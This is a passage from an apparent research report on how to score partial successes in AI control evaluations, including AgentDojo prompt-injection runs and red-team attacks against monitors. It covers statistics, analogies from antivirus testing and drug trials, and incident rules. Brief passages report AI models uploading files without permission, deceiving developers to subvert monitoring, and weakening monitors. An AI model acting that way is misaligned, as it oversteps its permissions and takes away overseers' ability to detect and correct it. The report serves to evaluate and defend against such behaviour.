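The mix of levels also reflects the goals that Owiredu-Ashley chose. Only two of the five goals could lead to L6, and none aimed at L5, which a single tool in the environment could produce. With more goals that could lead to L5 or L6, both groups might have had many more runs at those levels, and the comparison would have been less fragile. The attack also didn't change with the defence or the score, so we can't tell from the log what a red team would have done if severe outcomes had earned it more credit.

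Some grades would change in another setting. AgentDojo's file store keeps no earlier versions, so the program treats adding text to a file as irreversible. In a store that keeps earlier versions, the same action would drop from L3 to L2. The program can grade only attacks with an identifiable target, so Owiredu-Ashley left out one attack goal because its recipients varied.

The method's advantage is its low cost. All 410 runs and the judging came to less than $15, and the program can regrade stored logs without calling a model. Anyone who has logs from a control evaluation could regrade them the same way and at least find out whether the ranking changes with the weights.

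### Half credit for asking the user

Antivirus programs sometimes neither block a threat nor miss it, but ask the user what to do. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing organisation, calls the case user-dependent if the computer is infected after the user makes the worst choice. Its testers always click "Allow" or the equivalent. As AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology* explains, a product that stops the threat anyway still gets full credit. For the user-dependent cases it gets half:

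protection rate = share blocked + ½ × share user-dependent

AV-Comparatives' *Whole Product Dynamic “Real-World” Protection Test* (2017) tested 21 products against 1,955 threats, and the scoring rule changed their order. Emsisoft blocked 1,827 threats, left 125 for the user to decide and let three through. McAfee blocked 1,910 and let 45 through. McAfee ranks higher if only outright blocks count, but Emsisoft does if the 125 user decisions also count as blocked.

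| How user-dependent cases count | Emsisoft | McAfee |
|---|---|---|
| As blocked | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| As half (the published rule) | 96.6% | 97.7% |
| As infections | 93.5% | 97.7% |

Emsisoft came 20th of 21 under AV-Comparatives' published rule, but it would have tied for third if only certain infections had counted. It had 3 certain infections and 125 user-dependent cases, while the other product in the comparison had 45 infections and no user-dependent cases. If a user-dependent case does w times the harm of an infection, the two products tie when 3 + 125w = 45, so Emsisoft is safer if w is less than about 0.34.

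Here the partial-harm weight is the chance that a user lets the threat run. AV-Comparatives doesn't claim to have measured it, and notes that readers may count these cases as protected or not, depending on what they would do themselves. But someone could measure it by showing the same warnings to real users. If users click "Allow" more than a third of the time, McAfee is safer. A control evaluation has the same kind of outcome when a protocol refers a suspicious action to a human reviewer and the test ends there. The weight is then the reviewer's error rate, so evaluators don't have to assume a half.

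The products also weren't compared at equal usefulness. McAfee wrongly blocked 99 legitimate sites and files, while Emsisoft blocked two and prompted the user about 25. AV-Comparatives lowers the awards of products with too many false alarms. It lowered McAfee's award and even Trend Micro's, although Trend Micro had stopped all 1,955 threats.

User-dependent infections had almost disappeared by AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test July-October 2024* (2024). Only Quick Heal had any, with one in 471 cases, and it came last with or without the half credit. The half-credit rule still affected the false-alarm scores, because a question to the user counts as half a false alarm. Avast had 13 false alarms (three blocks and ten questions) and McAfee had ten, all blocks. McAfee therefore did better on the plain count, but Avast did better on the weighted score, with 8 to McAfee's 10.

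### Penalties for each stage of an attack

*Security Evaluation Test Report Enterprise Endpoint Security* (2025), from the British testing company SE Labs, uses a finer scale. A product earns one point for detecting a threat, two for blocking it before it starts and one for removing all significant traces. If the threat runs before the product stops it, the product earns one point instead of the two for blocking. It loses up to five points if the system is compromised. In attacks aimed at a specific target, the penalty grows with each stage of the attack.

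| What the attacker achieves | Added penalty | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a command that reveals something about the system | 1 | 1 |
| Copies out a document | 1 | 2 |
| Gains the highest level of privileges | 2 | 4 |
| Uses those privileges, for instance to steal credentials | 1 | 5 |

Perfect handling scores +4, an undetected attack that gets no further than one successful command scores −1, and a complete undetected attack scores −5. The first command therefore removes five of the nine points between perfect handling and a complete attack, a partial-harm weight of 0.56. Comparing only the penalties would put the weight at one fifth, because that leaves out the points a product would have earned by stopping the threat. A scale that mixes rewards and penalties can weight partial success much more heavily than its authors may have intended, and this is hard to see from the penalties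 alone.

None of this changed the order of the products in the 2025 report. Weighting has little effect when the best products stop nearly every threat. Five of the seven products stopped all 100 threats, and their weighted ratings ranged from 398 to 400 points out of 400. Microsoft's product let one threat through and scored 391, while Trellix's let four through and scored 372. BetaNews' *Endpoint security products failing against targeted attacks* (2022) describes a similar result from an earlier round, in which three consumer products stopped every targeted attack but only two of them kept a perfect weighted rating.

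SE Labs calls its weights an opinion and invites readers to apply their own to the raw counts. That is good practice, but the table it refers them to gives only the numbers detected, blocked, neutralised and compromised. Readers who want to change the stage penalties would also need to know how far each targeted attack got.

### When the vendors do the counting

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, publishes detailed results from its ATT&CK Evaluations but gives no score and does not rank the vendors. Testers imitate known hacking groups and record how each security product responds to each step of the attack. A product may miss the step, record the event without recognising it as an attack, or raise an alarm with more or less explanation.

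Soon after the Carbanak+FIN7 round of the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK evaluations, named for the groups it imitated, a vendor emailed the research firm Forrester claiming to have "dominated" it. CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across all 20 steps of the same round. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* that those steps contained 174 substeps, and that CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of them and raised no alarm for more than half of the rest.

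Shen and colleagues calculated two rates for each product, and for CrowdStrike and FireEye the order changes between them.

| Measure | CrowdStrike | FireEye |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps recorded, with or without an alarm | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| Share of the recorded steps that raised an alarm | 46.2% | 90.3% |
| Share of all small steps that raised an alarm | 40% | 71% |

The third row, the product of the first two, shows that the reversal isn't an artefact of their different denominators. (Shen and colleagues also report 88 recorded steps without an alarm for CrowdStrike, which would make its second figure 42% but leave the order unchanged.) CrowdStrike ranks first only if a record without an alarm is worth more than about three quarters of an alarm. It might be worth that much to a company whose analysts read the records every day, but an attack in progress will usually continue until something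 raises an alarm.

Shen and colleagues also tried a graded score, which gives four points for an alarm that identifies the technique, three for one that identifies the attacker's purpose, two for a general alarm and one for a silent record. They chose these weights intuitively and say that others could adjust them. The denominator is a bigger problem than the weights, because the score averages over recorded steps only. A product that explained ten steps perfectly and missed 90 would get 100%. An evaluator who averaged harm over only the attacks that had some effect would make a similar mistake, because a protocol that stopped 99 attacks in 100 could then score worse than one that stopped none.

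Giving credit for every detection also rewards products that raise alarms about ordinary work. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* notes that some techniques in the 2024 test, such as opening a command shell, can be entirely innocent. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that three vendors' products blocked harmless activity in one of the tests in a later round. MITRE has since changed the detection part of the evaluation to favour accurate alerts that security staff can act on, but it still leaves others to decide how to weight the results.

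## How many test runs does each kind of score need?

Fifty runs per group were too few to rank spotlighting against no defence. The counts being compared were one and three, or 2% and 6%. If those were the true rates, evaluators would need roughly 400 runs per group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A graded score often needs fewer runs than a binary one because it uses more of the detail in each run, but it can need far more when a rare outcome accounts for most of the harm.

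### What a yes-or-no score throws away

The usual benchmark assumes that outcomes follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. Suppose a better safeguard shifts the whole curve down by a small fraction δ of a standard deviation. An evaluator who averages n outcomes measures that shift with a standard error of 1/√n. One who only counts the runs above a line c sees their share, p, fall by about δ × φ(c), where φ(c) is the height of the curve at the line. The standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing each change by its standard error, squaring and comparing the two gives the fraction of the information that the count keeps:

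φ(c)² / (p(1 − p))

At the median, φ(c)² is 1/(2π) and p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the fraction is 2/π, or about 64%. The binary score then needs about 1.6 times as many runs, and that multiple grows as the line moves away from the median.

| Share of runs above the line | Information kept | Runs needed, relative to the full scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 34% | 2.9 times |
| 5% | 22% | 4.5 times |
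| 1% | 7% | 14 times |

Few attacks meet a strict win condition, so scoring by one takes many test runs. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, compared splitting a variable at its mean to discarding 38% of the cases, and warned that the loss grows as the split moves away from the mean. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020) reports the same pattern in models of disease, with the largest losses when prevalence is close to 0% or 100%.

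Scoring on a few levels recovers most of the information that a pass/fail score loses. According to *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006), the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. For a normal outcome, five groups of equal size keep about 90% of the information if each result is scored as its group's average. Ranks also keep most of the information. According to the statistical appendix of *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), a survey study, paired tests are about 64% efficient if they use only the direction of each difference, but about 95% efficient if they also rank the differences by size.

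Medical researchers seem to underestimate how much information a binary outcome loses. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026) compares 21,435 randomised trials, two thirds of which had a binary outcome. The trials with binary outcomes were larger on average, yet they had larger standard errors and fewer significant results. Some outcomes, such as death, are naturally binary, but in many cases the researchers had split a continuous measurement in two.

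Grading can also add noise. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* examines a scale for how well patients respond to lithium. In simulated data where the ratings were reliable at only one end of the scale, splitting the scores into two groups near that end gave more statistical power than using the full score. A control evaluation could have the same problem if a model judge recognises complete thefts but grades partial ones almost at random.

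### When no attack fully succeeds

Outcomes in a control evaluation rarely follow a bell curve, because most attacks fail completely. Sometimes no attack fully succeeds, and the measured attack success rate is zero even though the true rate may be higher. If each attack has a chance p of full success, the chance of seeing no full successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

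If 300 runs produce no full success, we can claim that the full success rate is below about 1%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 runs with no full success. The defence that stopped every attack in 55 AgentDojo runs could still have had a true attack success rate of about 5% on that check. Even 1% may be too high for a model that can keep trying after a failure.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. If a red team repeats 30 attacks ten times each, and each attack either always works or never does, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent results, so the bound is about 10%. The bound also applies only to attacks like those tested, not to those of a stronger attacker.

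### When a rare outcome does most of the harm

Consider an attack that does 1 unit of harm in 10% of runs and 1,000 units in 0.1% of runs. Its mean harm is

0.1 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.1

and the rare outcome accounts for 91% of it. In 300 runs, that outcome is absent 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰), and the estimated mean is then about 0.1. If it occurs once, the estimate jumps to about 3.4. The estimate is therefore almost never close to the true value.

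The usual error bars don't show that the estimated mean is too low when the test runs happen to include no severe outcome. The standard 95% interval is then about 0.07 to 0.13, far below the true mean. By the rule of three, the same runs are compatible with a severe outcome in up to 1% of attacks, so the mean harm could be as high as 10.

The next table shows how many runs are needed to reduce the standard error to a fifth of the score. Its first example is the earlier one in which 16% of attacks leaked three credentials and 4% leaked all ten, with a partial-harm weight of 0.15.

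| Score | Credential example | Rare severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful effect | 100 | 220 |
| Graded harm | 240 | 20,600 |
| Worst outcome only | 600 | 25,000 |

In the credential example, grading needs less than half as many runs as the strict win condition. In the other example it needs nearly as many, because almost all the harm comes from the outcome that the strict condition counts. Counting any harmful effect always needs the fewest runs in these examples, but it gives 1 unit of harm the same score as 1,000 units.

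Too few runs can also reverse a ranking. Call the protocol in this example A, and suppose that attacks on protocol B do 1 unit of harm in 20% of runs and 1,000 units in 0.05%. B is safer because its mean harm is 0.7, which is lower than A's. But with 300 runs of each, there is a 74% chance that A's severe outcome never occurs, and A will then nearly always look safer. The evaluators would usually choose the wrong protocol even if they scored the harm of every outcome correctly. Multiplying stage success rates can reduce the number of runs needed if the stages cover every likely route to the severe outcome.

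### Deaths and heart attacks in one count

Drug trials have a similar difficulty, because the worst outcome, death, is often rare. Researchers therefore use composite endpoints, which count a patient who either dies or has a milder event such as a heart attack. *The Role of Sodium-Glucose Cotransporter-2 Inhibitors in Heart Failure Management* explains that the extra events make the estimate more precise, so the trial can be smaller or shorter. It also lists three conditions for these endpoints that Montori and colleagues proposed in 2005. The events should matter about equally to patients, occur at similar rates and respond similarly to the treatment. Partial and full successes in a control evaluation may well meet none of these conditions.

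This mattered in a trial that Mentzer, Bartels and colleagues (2008) report in *Sodium-Hydrogen Exchange Inhibition by Cariporide*. They gave 5,761 high-risk patients having heart bypass surgery either a placebo or cariporide, a drug meant to protect the heart muscle.

| Within five days | Placebo | Cariporide |
|---|---|---|
| Death or non-fatal heart attack | 20.3% | 16.6% |
| Non-fatal heart attack | 18.9% | 14.4% |
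| Death | 1.5% | 2.2% |

The trial met its main goal, with a p-value of 0.0002 for the composite. But cariporide's benefit came entirely from fewer heart attacks, and more patients died on the drug. The safety board recommended stopping the trial early because of the deaths and an increase in strokes and similar events. Mentzer and colleagues concluded that doctors were unlikely ever to use cariporide, although the difference in deaths was no longer significant at six months.

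At five days, the drug had raised the death rate by 0.7 percentage points and lowered the rate of non-fatal heart attacks by 4.5 points. It therefore did less harm overall only if a heart attack was at least 0.16 times as bad as a death, which is the crossover weight described earlier. The composite uses a weight of 1, which treats the two as equally bad.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between groups, a trial needs about 1,700 patients per group for the composite and about 5,800 for deaths. This trial had about 2,900 per group, so it had roughly an even chance of detecting the rise in deaths. A trial with only 1,700 per group would probably have missed it.

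A composite can also leave out some harms. *Effects of extended-release metoprolol succinate in patients undergoing non-cardiac surgery* (POISE Study Group, 2008) reports a trial of a beta blocker in 8,351 surgical patients. The drug reduced a composite of cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack and non-fatal cardiac arrest from 6.9% to 5.8%, but total deaths rose from 2.3% to 3.1% and strokes from 0.5% to 1.0%. The composite did not count non-fatal strokes or non-cardiovascular deaths, and the latter accounted for 15 of the 32 extra deaths.

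### The win ratio

*The win ratio* (Pocock, Ariti and colleagues, 2012) proposes comparing patients in pairs, one from each group, starting with the worst outcome. If one patient died earlier, the other patient's treatment wins. If death doesn't decide the pair, the comparison moves on to a milder event, such as a hospital stay. A pair that is still undecided is a tie. The win ratio is the number of wins divided by the number of losses.

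The same method works for protocols. Suppose three attacks on protocol A end in one failure and two partial successes, while three attacks on protocol B end in two failures and one full success. The table shows which protocol does better in each of the nine possible pairs.

| | B: failure | B: failure | B: full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: failure | Tie | Tie | A |
| A: partial success | B | B | A |
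| A: partial success | B | B | A |

A wins three pairs and loses four, so its win ratio is 0.75 and B ranks first, even though only B let an attack fully succeed. A would rank first on mean harm if a partial success did less than half the harm of a full one. The win ratio compares pairs on the worst outcome first, but it counts a win on a minor outcome as much as a win on a severe one.

The order of severity matters only in pairs where both attacks did some harm. When most attacks fail, such pairs are rare, so the win ratio ranks protocols almost the same way as counting the attacks that did any harm. In the earlier fixed-attack example, attacks against A fully succeeded in 1% of runs and partly succeeded in 2%, while the rates against B were 0.5% and 10%. A's win ratio is about 3.7, which favors A even if partial successes do almost no harm and B is therefore safer.

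It would not have exposed the problem with cariporide either. Using the five-day rates and ignoring when events happened, the patient on cariporide would do better in 1,723 of 10,000 random pairs and worse in 1,363. The win ratio is therefore 1.26 in favour of the drug despite the extra deaths, because deaths decide only 364 of the pairs.

The other 6,914 pairs are ties, which the win ratio ignores. Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, argue that this exaggerates the effect. They usually prefer the win odds, which add half the ties to each side. For cariporide, the win odds are only 1.07. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, recommend reporting the win ratio alongside the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, which is 3.6 percentage points for cariporide. Both measures show the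 size of the effect better, but neither changes which side is ahead.

The win ratio doesn't always save runs either. In EMPEROR-Reduced, a trial of a heart-failure drug, the usual composite analysis gave a z-score (the effect divided by its standard error) of 4.41. The win ratio gave 3.99, so it would need about 22% more patients to reach the same z-score. Replacing the time to the first hospital stay with the number of stays lowered the z-score to 3.94, and using the total days in hospital lowered it to 3.91. One possible reason, Pocock and colleagues suggest, is that a few patients have very many repeat stays.

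Researchers can make a win ratio more precise by adding common, mild outcomes at the bottom of the hierarchy, but they may learn little about the severe ones. The DAPA-MI trial originally measured cardiovascular deaths and hospital stays for heart failure in patients who had had a heart attack. These proved too rare, so the researchers switched to a hierarchy of seven outcomes that ended with weight loss. The win ratio was 1.34 and highly significant, but most of the advantage came from weight loss, and the original measure showed no effect. Similarly, evaluators who added blocked attempts and trivial leaks to their list of outcomes could get a clear winner from a few hundred runs without learning which protocol better prevents fully successful attacks.

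## Which score should a safety claim rest on?

A developer runs a control evaluation to support a claim, usually within a safety case. The safety case's overall conclusion is that the system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context" (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Test runs can support that conclusion only after someone turns "acceptably safe" into a claim that the runs could contradict, and which score to use depends on that claim.

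A claim that a protocol prevents one particular catastrophe, such as the theft of a complete weight file, needs a win condition for that catastrophe, and partial-harm weights are irrelevant to it. Testing can show that an attack's chance of success is probably below some figure, but not that it is zero. By the rule of three, that figure is about 1% after 300 runs without a success. The measured rate is also for a single attack, while the claim covers a whole deployment. If one attack in 200 succeeds and the model can make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

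A claim that expected harm is below some limit needs a graded score and a unit of harm. A score of 0.02 means that expected harm per attack is 2% of full harm, which readers can compare with the limit only if the developer states what full harm would cost. If full harm would cost $50 million, expected harm is $1 million per attack.

A developer can claim that protocol A is safer than protocol B if A scores better at every plausible weight and allows as much useful work. This claim requires neither a limit nor a unit. But A may still be too dangerous to use.

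### Four pass-or-fail rules

A decision to deploy needs a limit, and evaluators can set one in at least four ways.

Evaluators can count only attacks that complete the full objective, and pass a protocol if few enough do. This suits the theft of a weight file that is useless until the last piece arrives, and a program can usually check whether the objective was completed. But whoever writes the objective can make the test easier to pass. Requiring the attacker to get all ten credentials, in one session, without detection, lowers the success rate without making anyone safer. Even if the objective isn't written to make passing easier, a protocol that let the attacker take nine of the ten credentials in every run would pass.

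A gate on any harmful effect is much stricter, so passing it is very informative. With full harm set to 1, a protocol that lets through some harm in fewer than 1% of attacks has an expected harm below 0.01, however partial successes are weighted. Failing the gate is much less informative, because the failures may all be trivial leaks. A developer who has to pass may also use safeguards against trivial leaks when those safeguards would do more good elsewhere. The blue team that tuned its audits to this score moved three quarters of them to the early steps of an attack and let full attempts succeed 15% of the time.

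Expected harm lies between the rate of full successes and the rate of at least partial successes, so reporting both rates often makes weights unnecessary. In the earlier example, 4% of attacks leaked all ten credentials and 20% leaked at least one. Under any weights, the protocol fails an expected-harm limit of 0.03 and passes a limit of 0.25. Evaluators have to argue about weights only if the limit lies between 0.04 and 0.20.

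A developer can base a safety claim on a limit on expected graded harm. This rule counts every outcome in proportion to its harm, and the developer can multiply the result by the chance that the model attacks at all. But enough small harms count the same as a catastrophe. Two complete thefts in 100 attacks score the same as 100 fragments worth 0.02 each, although many developers would find the thefts unacceptable and the fragments a nuisance. In principle, such a developer has set the weight of a fragment too high. But nobody knows these weights precisely, and a rule that depends entirely on them has no protection against a bad guess.

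The remaining rule sets one limit on severe outcomes and another on the expected harm from all other outcomes. A protocol therefore can't make up for an extra catastrophe by preventing many small leaks. However, the developer has to justify two limits, and the rule treats an outcome just below the severe threshold far more leniently than one just above it. The rule also can't rank two protocols if each meets only one of the limits.

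### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies all four rules to invented results from 1,000 attacks in each running case.

In the credential case, 4 runs leak all ten keys, 12 leak three keys, including the administrator key (harm 1), and 24 leak three read-only keys (harm 0.03). In the weight-file case, 2 runs copy the whole file and 300 copy 40% of it (harm 0.02). In the monitor case, 8 runs do full harm and 100 lower the detection rate from 0.95 to 0.80 (harm 0.15). The limits are also invented.

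| Case | Full objective (limit 1%) | Any effect (limit 5%) | Expected harm (limit 0.02) | Severe outcomes (limit 1%); harm from the rest (limit 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | 0.4%, pass | 4.0%, pass | 0.017, pass | 1.6%; 0.001, fail |
| Weight file | 0.2%, pass | 30.2%, fail | 0.008, pass | 0.2%; 0.006, pass |
| Monitor | 0.8%, pass | 10.8%, fail | 0.023, fail | 0.8%; 0.015, fail |

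Only the severe gate catches the credential problem. The 12 runs that leaked the administrator key did full harm without completing the full objective. The expected harm score counts them correctly, but the protocol still passes because there is so little other harm that the severe leaks can account for nearly all the harm the limit allows.

For the weight file, only the gate on any effect counts against the safety claim. That result would be right if the attacker could keep the pieces, since three runs that copied different parts could complete the file. The scoring weight of 0.02 assumes that the attacker can't keep them. If it can, evaluators should apply all four rules to linked runs.

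The monitor result assumes that one undetected attack is enough. If the attacker needs three, the weight falls to about 0.008 and expected harm to 0.009, so the protocol passes every rule except the gate on any effect.

These verdicts don't account for sampling error. Eight of 1,000 attacks fully succeeded against the monitor protocol, so the true rate could be as high as about 1.4% at 95% confidence. The protocol's pass on the full objective therefore wouldn't support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

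The severe gate with a separate budget is the best default of the four for deployment decisions. A mistaken weight can still change whether a system meets the budget, but it can't make an additional severe outcome acceptable. Evaluators should define severe outcomes by harm, not by the share of the objective completed, or they will fail to count the administrator key as severe.

### Incomplete harm in California and EU rules

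Lawmakers have faced a similar choice in deciding which real incidents developers must report. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers of the largest models. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
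- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

All of these are thresholds, and the definition of a catastrophic risk contains another. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Ten unrelated incidents that each did $200 million in damage would not meet this threshold.

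According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, amendments added the injury condition for weight theft and loss of control. If nobody gets hurt, the theft clause doesn't apply, whether thieves copy 40% of a weight file or all of it. In terms of the two-part formula, the clause counts the harm that lies ahead only after it has happened.

The deception clause is closer to the nuclear regulators' method. It requires no injury, so a weakened monitor can qualify because of the danger it creates. The act gives no figure for "materially". The clause also excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour, so a developer doesn't have to report a red team's success against a monitor as an incident. The result could still reach the state, because large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The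 act prescribes no metric for those summaries.

Once an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The EU uses thresholds and grades together. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes the article that sets this duty from the one on high-risk systems. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers who sign it can meet the reporting duty for general-purpose models. The table gives three of the deadlines, as reported in BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

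| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes this as reporting according to severity, but the deadlines would make poor harm weights. A cybersecurity breach has a shorter deadline than serious harm to someone's health, perhaps because a breach may still be spreading. The word "serious" in every row also sets a threshold that an incident has to pass before any deadline applies.

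ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the duty extends to harm that a model is "reasonably suspected" to have caused. This lowers the standard of proof for the cause but not the amount of harm required. Whether a stolen fragment of a weight file counts as a serious cybersecurity breach depends on the developer's judgment. A weakened monitor that has let nothing through fits none of the three rows. The Next Web points to the same gap in a case where OpenAI's agents filled a dormant wiki with posts, which was misaligned behaviour without measurable harm.

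Near misses belong in a developer's own records. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that the European Commission considers it essential to track information that may signal a coming serious incident, because such information is easily lost.

### OpenAI's stated rules

In 2026 OpenAI published several documents on how it handles misbehaviour by its own models. They contain triggers for pausing, investigating and disclosing, but little on how to score a partly successful attack.

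OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". In the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 lists the main rules: a priority alert that nobody acknowledges in time pauses the run, any senior leader reviewing the safety case can veto the run, and severe misalignment incidents require an investigation with published findings. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should set blocking thresholds for models that recognise tests, and that the guidelines cover training but not deployment. As these two accounts describe them, the guidelines include no rule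 for scoring partial success and no definition of "severe".

OpenAI's monitoring rule also doesn't depend on the amount of harm. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff must pause any activity that has probably crossed a critical security boundary unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule makes sense for an emergency stop, because staff have to act before they know how much damage has occurred. As a safety metric, it would have the same fault as counting attempts, since a crossing that achieved nothing would count as much as a catastrophe.

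OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) comes closest to using a grade. The company replayed a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the actions they missed were "all judged to be low-severity". One of the post's three examples never took effect. The post gives no severity scale and doesn't identify who judged the actions, so outsiders can't tell whether an action that did nothing gets the same grade as one that did slight damage.

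In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* also introduced a system for disclosing incidents. The system gives priority to new mechanisms, changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge safety assumptions (IT-Online, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*, 2026). The deadline is six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Complex cases have no fixed timetable (Gulf News, *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). The tracks therefore don't indicate severity, since a serious but simple incident could become public before a trivial one that is harder to explain.

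OpenAI's first six reports included partial successes. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes two incidents in which a model uploaded a file without permission but then failed to accomplish what the upload was for. The reports state any harm done, but ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's warning that they don't reflect how often misalignment occurs. Evaluators can use the reports to find outcomes that belong on a harm scale, but not to estimate how likely those outcomes are.

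OpenAI sets a far higher threshold for the worst harms than California does. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though its safeguards also address lesser harms. An attack that did $5 billion in damage could therefore be a full success under California's threshold but a partial one under OpenAI's. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks under both the California and EU laws, so the company now works with several thresholds for severe harm.

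OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and the company evaluates whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. A control evaluation could inform that review under any of the four rules above. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks remains the clearest example of a developer publishing severity grades, but it rates methods of bypassing a model's safeguards, not the outcomes of attacks by the model.

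### A minimum report

Without an agreed rule, evaluators can at least publish enough data for readers to apply their own. The table shows a minimum report for the fixed-attack comparison of protocols A and B, with 1,000 attacks on each.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Full outcome distribution | A: 970 runs leak nothing, 20 leak three credentials, 10 leak all ten. B: 895, 100 and 5 |
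| Win line | All ten credentials leak |
| Weights, and who chose them | Three credentials count as 0.15; an outside reviewer set this before testing |
| Weight at which the ranking flips | 0.0625 (95% range: zero to about 0.16) |
| Score the red team had to maximise | Graded harm, using the weight above |

Neither protocol supports a claim that fewer than 1% of attacks fully succeed, because even B, with five successes, could have a true rate slightly above 1%. Both support a claim that expected harm is below 0.03, because their scores (0.013 for A and 0.020 for B) stay below that limit after allowing for sampling error.

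Those two scores make the claim that A is safer than B look more certain than it is. The flip point depends on the difference between 10 full successes and 5, which could easily be chance. If the true rates of full success are equal, A is safer at any weight above zero, but if the gap is wider than it appears, B could be safer even at 0.15. With 10,000 attacks on each protocol and the same rates, the range for the flip point would narrow to about 0.03 to 0.09, and A would clearly be safer at a weight of 0.15. Evaluators should publish this range along with the flip point.

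It matters who sets the weights, because a developer who sets them after reading the log can choose the winner. OpenAI's guidelines already include a possible check on this. 卜 reports that a member of another team must look for gaps in the safety case and write a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. That person could rescore the log with different weights and report whether the verdict changes.

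Readers also need to know what the red team was trying to maximise, because they can change the weights in such a report but can't score attacks that nobody tried.
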